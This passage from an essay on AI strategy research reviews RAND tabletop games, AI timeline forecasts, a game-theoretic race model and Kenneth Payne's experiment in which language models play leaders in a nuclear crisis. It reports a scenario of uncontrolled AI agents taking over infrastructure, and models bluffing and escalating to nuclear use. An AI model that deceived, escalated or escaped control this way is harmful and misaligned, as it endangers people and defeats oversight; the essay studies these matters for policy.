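| Universities and small institutes | Mostly grants and donations | Models on public release, and whatever companies choose to share | Anyone they can persuade |
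| AI laboratories | Investors and customers | Their own unreleased models, research and plans | The laboratory itself |
| Government bodies | Taxpayers | Secret intelligence, and some models before release | Ministers and officials |

The data that matter most, such as what unreleased models can do and how much they speed up research, belong to the companies, so a security clearance is less useful than it was to Wohlstetter. Meetings can help a little. Sunnylands (2026), a retreat centre in California, describes a three-day meeting RAND held there in May, where security officials from six federal agencies, congressional staff, researchers and leaders of several AI laboratories played through a "cyber surprise".

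### Games with no opponent

RAND's main tool is a kind of game called "The Day After". RAND analysts used the method to study nuclear proliferation before they applied it to cyberwar, according to *Strategic Information Warfare*. The AI version takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen people play the president's senior security advisers, an expert briefs them on a crisis, and they discuss what to recommend. Then the crisis takes a new turn and they discuss it again, while notetakers record what they wanted to know and what they wished they had.

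*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one such game. In the scenario, a cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones and robots across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls, and that they are spreading through the world's computers and taking over factories.

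The players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If the AI was acting alone, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They could not do both, so they asked for a faster way to identify an attacker. They also wanted a list of the infrastructure to disconnect first. They doubted that the government could order a wide shutdown. Some steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be infected.

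A Day After game can usefully show, in two hours, what American officials don't know, but it has a serious limit. It can't show how an opponent would respond to their decisions, because nobody plays China, an AI company or the AI. RAND writes the second turn in advance, so the AI agents spread no matter what the players recommended in the first. In the Berlin games, each side had to respond to moves the other chose, and the Sigma games could forecast Hanoi's response to bombing because someone was playing Hanoi.

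The players were also mostly analysts. Of the 50 players in the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials. Smith and colleagues do not yet use the results to recommend policies, and say they would need many more runs of a scenario before doing so.

In another game, the players learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year, and then that an American company says it has reached AGI and wants government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports the results of six runs. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing. The game made the disagreement clear but could not settle it,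 because the players were applying beliefs they had brought with them.

The programme keeps growing. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 people about a pandemic that begins when an AI-designed virus escapes by accident. The players' first priority was better biological surveillance, which would also be useful against natural diseases. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members whose government had backed an AI model that criminals were exploiting. Rich Girven, who works on the RAND games, defends them as a source of structured feedback in a field that is "still largely speculative". That defence is fair as long as readers remember that the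 feedback comes from other people's opinions.

### Forecasts twenty years apart

How much time is left affects almost every choice in AI strategy, and leading forecasters disagree about it by some twenty years.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They mean roughly that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than replace its AIs with the best human team in the world. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Before this update, even the one with the earliest forecast had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at only 50 per cent.

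Their main new evidence was an estimate from METR. It put Anthropic's progress at about twice the historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. This implies that AI by itself is multiplying the pace by about

$$2^{0.8}\approx 1.7.$$

The low and high ends of METR's range give 1.2 and 2.4. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had described a way to turn a speed-up in coding into a date. They take the amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1, estimate how long this excess takes to double, and extend the trend. A similar calculation for research shows how much the date depends on the starting speed-up and the doubling time. Suppose that the milestone is a tenfold speed-up and that the excess doubles every six months (both figures are invented). The milestone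 is then 22 months away starting from 1.7, about 32 months from 1.2, and about 16 months from 2.4. If the excess takes a year to double, the time from 1.7 becomes 44 months.

In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* puts the chance of this happening by 2100 at about 80 per cent. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) in 2047.

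Some of the difference comes from the questions, since a company could automate its research long before AI outperforms accountants, lawyers and all other desk workers. The panel also answered months before METR's estimate. But most of the disagreement is real, because beating top experts at virtually every task is at least as demanding as the panel's milestone, and the AI Futures team thinks it may well happen by the end of 2027.

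The disagreement seems to come mainly from different views of what happens once AI does AI research. METR (2025) worked with the institute on a pilot survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters because people were drawing such different conclusions from the same measurements. Some thought automated research would transform the economy, and others doubted its effects would be so dramatic. The 2026 panel shows a similar split between forecasts about tests and forecasts about jobs. Its superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2028, two years sooner than the experts did, but put the wider milestone almost two decades later.

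The forecasters also work differently. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and that most of the superforecasters had qualified through geopolitical tournaments. AI Futures Project's forecasters study the subject full time, but they are a small group who share a model. Their forecasts have also moved a lot. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025, then moved them earlier during 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. They deserve credit for responding to evidence and publishing the changes, but a government that planned around any one of these dates would soon have had to revise its plans.

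Despite their errors, the missile estimates of 1960 let readers see exactly where the agencies differed, because every agency was forecasting the same thing for the same date. Most AI forecasts cannot be compared in this way. An exception is the panel's question about how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. The superforecasters' median answer was 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the forecast was made. METR's tests can settle the question within weeks.

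### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, went back to the game that Flood and Dresher had tested at RAND in 1950. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating, which means taking less care. The first to reach AGI gets $A$ and the other gets $B$. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious one still comes first with probability $x$, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a cost $c$, which stands for catastrophe. A country with a cautious rival does better by accelerating if

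$$(0.5-x)(A-B)>c.$$

Suppose $A$ is 100, $B$ is 20 and $x$ is 0.3, so the left side is 16. If the harm from the catastrophe is less than 16, accelerating is the best choice whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is greater than 16, mutual caution is an equilibrium, but so is a race, because a country whose rival accelerates suffers the harm anyway.

Given these payoffs, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than 16 divided by $c$. That threshold is 80 per cent when the cost $c$ is 20, and 20 per cent when it is 80. Fear of AI therefore helps more if each government can check what the other is doing, which is why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on verification.

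In a second version AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let $p$ be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, $C$ the interim return when both are cautious, and $F$ the return to a country that accelerates alone. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual caution can last when

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\left[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c\right]<C-F.$$

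With the same figures and a cost of 10, the bracketed term is 6. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, caution has to be worth only about 0.7 more per round than racing. The required difference rises to 6 at 50 per cent and 54 at 90 per cent. Restraint is easiest while AGI seems far away, so a government that believes the AI Futures Project has more reason to race than one that believes the panel, even if the two governments agree about everything else.

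Abraham and colleagues call the model "mathematically neutral", though they acknowledge several simplifications, including that both countries see the same risks and rewards and that the odds of AGI never change. The algebra is neutral, but its results depend on quantities that nobody has measured, as did the payoff tables that Philip Green criticised in 1966. The value of the prize is also in dispute. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that the benefits of advanced AI will build up over years and that accidents will reduce them, so a country that comes second but handles accidents better could end up ahead. If this halved the gap between $A$ and $B$, a catastrophic loss of just over 8 would be enough to make mutual caution an equilibrium. Jackson's argument also rests on four invented futures rather than data.

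### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play national leaders in a nuclear crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries resembled the superpowers of about 1960. One had better technology and a young, Harvard-educated president, and the other had a larger army and an unpredictable premier.

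In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from thirty options adapted from Herman Kahn's escalation ladder, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described in words without numbers. Nuclear moves also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that raised them by one to three rungs, and only the side that had the accident was told that the escalation was accidental.

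At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions with an observable response, a category that includes alerts and threats as well as explosions. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of them. Once a side had reached the level of tactical nuclear use, the figure fell to 18 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

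GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly by showing restraint that they exploited, but won six of eight games with a deadline. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme move worse. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately.

The rules explain some of this. After each turn, territory moved towards the side that had escalated more, in proportion to the difference, and a side that gained enough territory won. A model that backed down after a nuclear threat would therefore usually lose territory. The 25 per cent also needs to be compared with how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary military moves, because the threat did not cause any de-escalation that would have happened without it. The 268 actions came from only 21 games, so they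 are not independent tests. The margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way if they were independent, but it is about 11 if actions within a game are moderately correlated (at 0.3, say).

A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It gave eight models multiple-choice questions about what a real country should do, and repeated each question five times. In questions about crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, though they recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so the difference in its behaviour probably has a lot to do with the task, which was to give advice once in this study and to win a long game in the other. The answers were also unstable, as a model gave the same answer all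 five times to only 43 per cent of the crisis questions.

Payne's experiment is good evidence that these three models could bluff, track an opponent's reputation and escalate very far under these rules, which matters if governments use such models to prepare advice. We can learn little from it about how people or states behave. Payne reads the results as support for Schelling and Kahn, but the models were trained on a great deal of writing about strategy, and the game's escalation ladder came from Kahn. Payne replies that the models played both sides and behaved differently from one another in the same setting, so the setting cannot have determined their moves. That is true, but it doesn't show that any of them behaved like a government. American officials who played crisis games in the 1960s kept avoiding nuclear war even when the organisers provoked them. Payne agrees that such simulations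 need calibrating against human behaviour, and that 21 games are too few to establish all of the findings.

### Is China racing?

Players of RAND's Two Moonshots game start from the premise that China has decided to race, and RAND's prisoner's dilemma gives both countries the same payoffs. Neither assumption is evidence of what the Chinese government wants. The missile forecasters of 1960 also had to assume what their opponent wanted.

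The evidence on whether China is racing to build AGI is mixed. In August 2025 its State Council issued a plan called "AI Plus", whose main targets are for how widely people and businesses use AI. A month later Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called superintelligence the ultimate goal. Those who think the race is already plain can cite statements like Wu's. Abraham and colleagues write that the aim of creating AGI is "explicit", though they also mention signs that the United States concentrates on the most advanced models and China on spreading them through the economy. The aim is explicit for several companies, but the Chinese government may not share it or be willing to spend what it takes. Counting chips and power stations would show what China could do, as satellite photographs did for Soviet missiles, but judging what it intends would still require studying its budgets, ministries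 and internal arguments.

### Companies and AI systems as actors

Abraham and colleagues leave out the tactics of companies and assume that governments guide them. That assumption is convenient for a two-player game but a poor description of the United States, where companies build the models, recruit most of the experts and lobby over the rules. Companies have also argued in public about which measure should be used to set limits on them. A company has to satisfy investors and customers, and can lose staff who think it reckless. It may also want a rule that restricts its competitors more than itself.

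Some models of AI developers exist. Abraham and colleagues cite one from 2016 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which rival teams decide how much safety to give up for speed, but object that it does not explain why the teams invest in the first place. The field seems to lack a study closer to Scott Sagan's work on nuclear accidents, which examined how real organisations behaved rather than how a sensible one would. Such a study would need company records, which the companies have little reason to share.

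The other missing actor is the AI itself. When players in the Robot Insurgency game learned that an AI was attacking them, they wanted an analysis of its motives and some idea of how to talk to it, but nobody could supply either. Researchers have tested models for deception and misbehaviour for years, but mostly one model at a time, while strategists need to know how several would behave when dealing with one another and with governments. Payne's games are a start. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's moves, and found that even models aware of the danger could be drawn into a spiral of escalation. Mazarr describes these experiments as anecdotal.

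### Studies that could change a decision

Wohlstetter's base study gave the Air Force a comparison of its options, with the cost of each. The reports on AI games instead end with lists of recommended capabilities and plans. One recommendation, "rapid AI and cyberanalysis," is sensible, but an official with a fixed budget would need to know what it costs, how much faster it would identify an attacker, and whether the same money would do more good if spent on backup systems for power and water.

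RAND could reasonably answer that the games come first because they show which studies are worth doing. There is also more detailed work, such as Aarne and Petrie's plan for tamper-resistant AI chips and the AI Futures Project's proposals for slowing American development. Still, it is hard to name an AI study that has changed a large government decision by comparing the alternatives numerically. One reason is that nobody has asked analysts to study such a decision, the way the Air Force did in 1951.

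### Independence and criticism

RAND says that its donors have no influence over its findings, and nothing in the reports suggests otherwise. But some of the donors have ties to the AI industry. Good Ventures, which helps fund the AGI centre, is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who helped fund the Robot Insurgency work, led Anthropic's first large investment round. Both have funded AI safety for years, and they probably influence the field more by choosing which subjects to fund than by affecting any conclusion. Jensen and colleagues have a more direct connection, since four of the seven work for Scale AI, which sells services to AI developers. However, they published their questions and the models' answers, so anyone can check the results.

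Nuclear strategy had a similar problem in the 1950s, because RAND's only client, the Air Force, wanted more bombers and later more missiles. The base study was protected from this pressure because its method was biased against its own conclusions and the Air Force spent months checking the work.

AI strategy has plenty of critics, and some of them work quickly. When readers of an online forum objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute had described the answers to one of its survey questions, the institute revised its report. *Introducing LEAP* now includes the correction and thanks the readers. Lifland and colleagues asked for corrections in the first paragraph of their November update. Few academic journals work so quickly, which is a fair point in favor of the view that this criticism is enough. But the criticism comes in bursts, mostly from volunteers, who can check arithmetic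 and wording but not a company's private data. In the arms control seminars of 1960, by contrast, the same people argued for months. Even that kind of criticism has limits. By Ellsberg's account, people at RAND argued bluntly with one another but did not challenge the missile forecasts.

Researchers also have less time for all this work than they used to. RAND ran the Robot Insurgency game in the spring of 2025 and set it in the following winter, so the date it imagined arrived within a year. Payne expected newer models to overtake the three he tested shortly. AI may also speed up the analysis, since models can play thousands of crisis games for the price of one retreat, but people will still have to find out whether the results mean anything. Wohlstetter's team took 22 months from the Air Force's question to its main results. An equally careful study begun in December 2026 would report in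 October 2028. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI will by then have been doing the laboratories' research for most of a year or longer.
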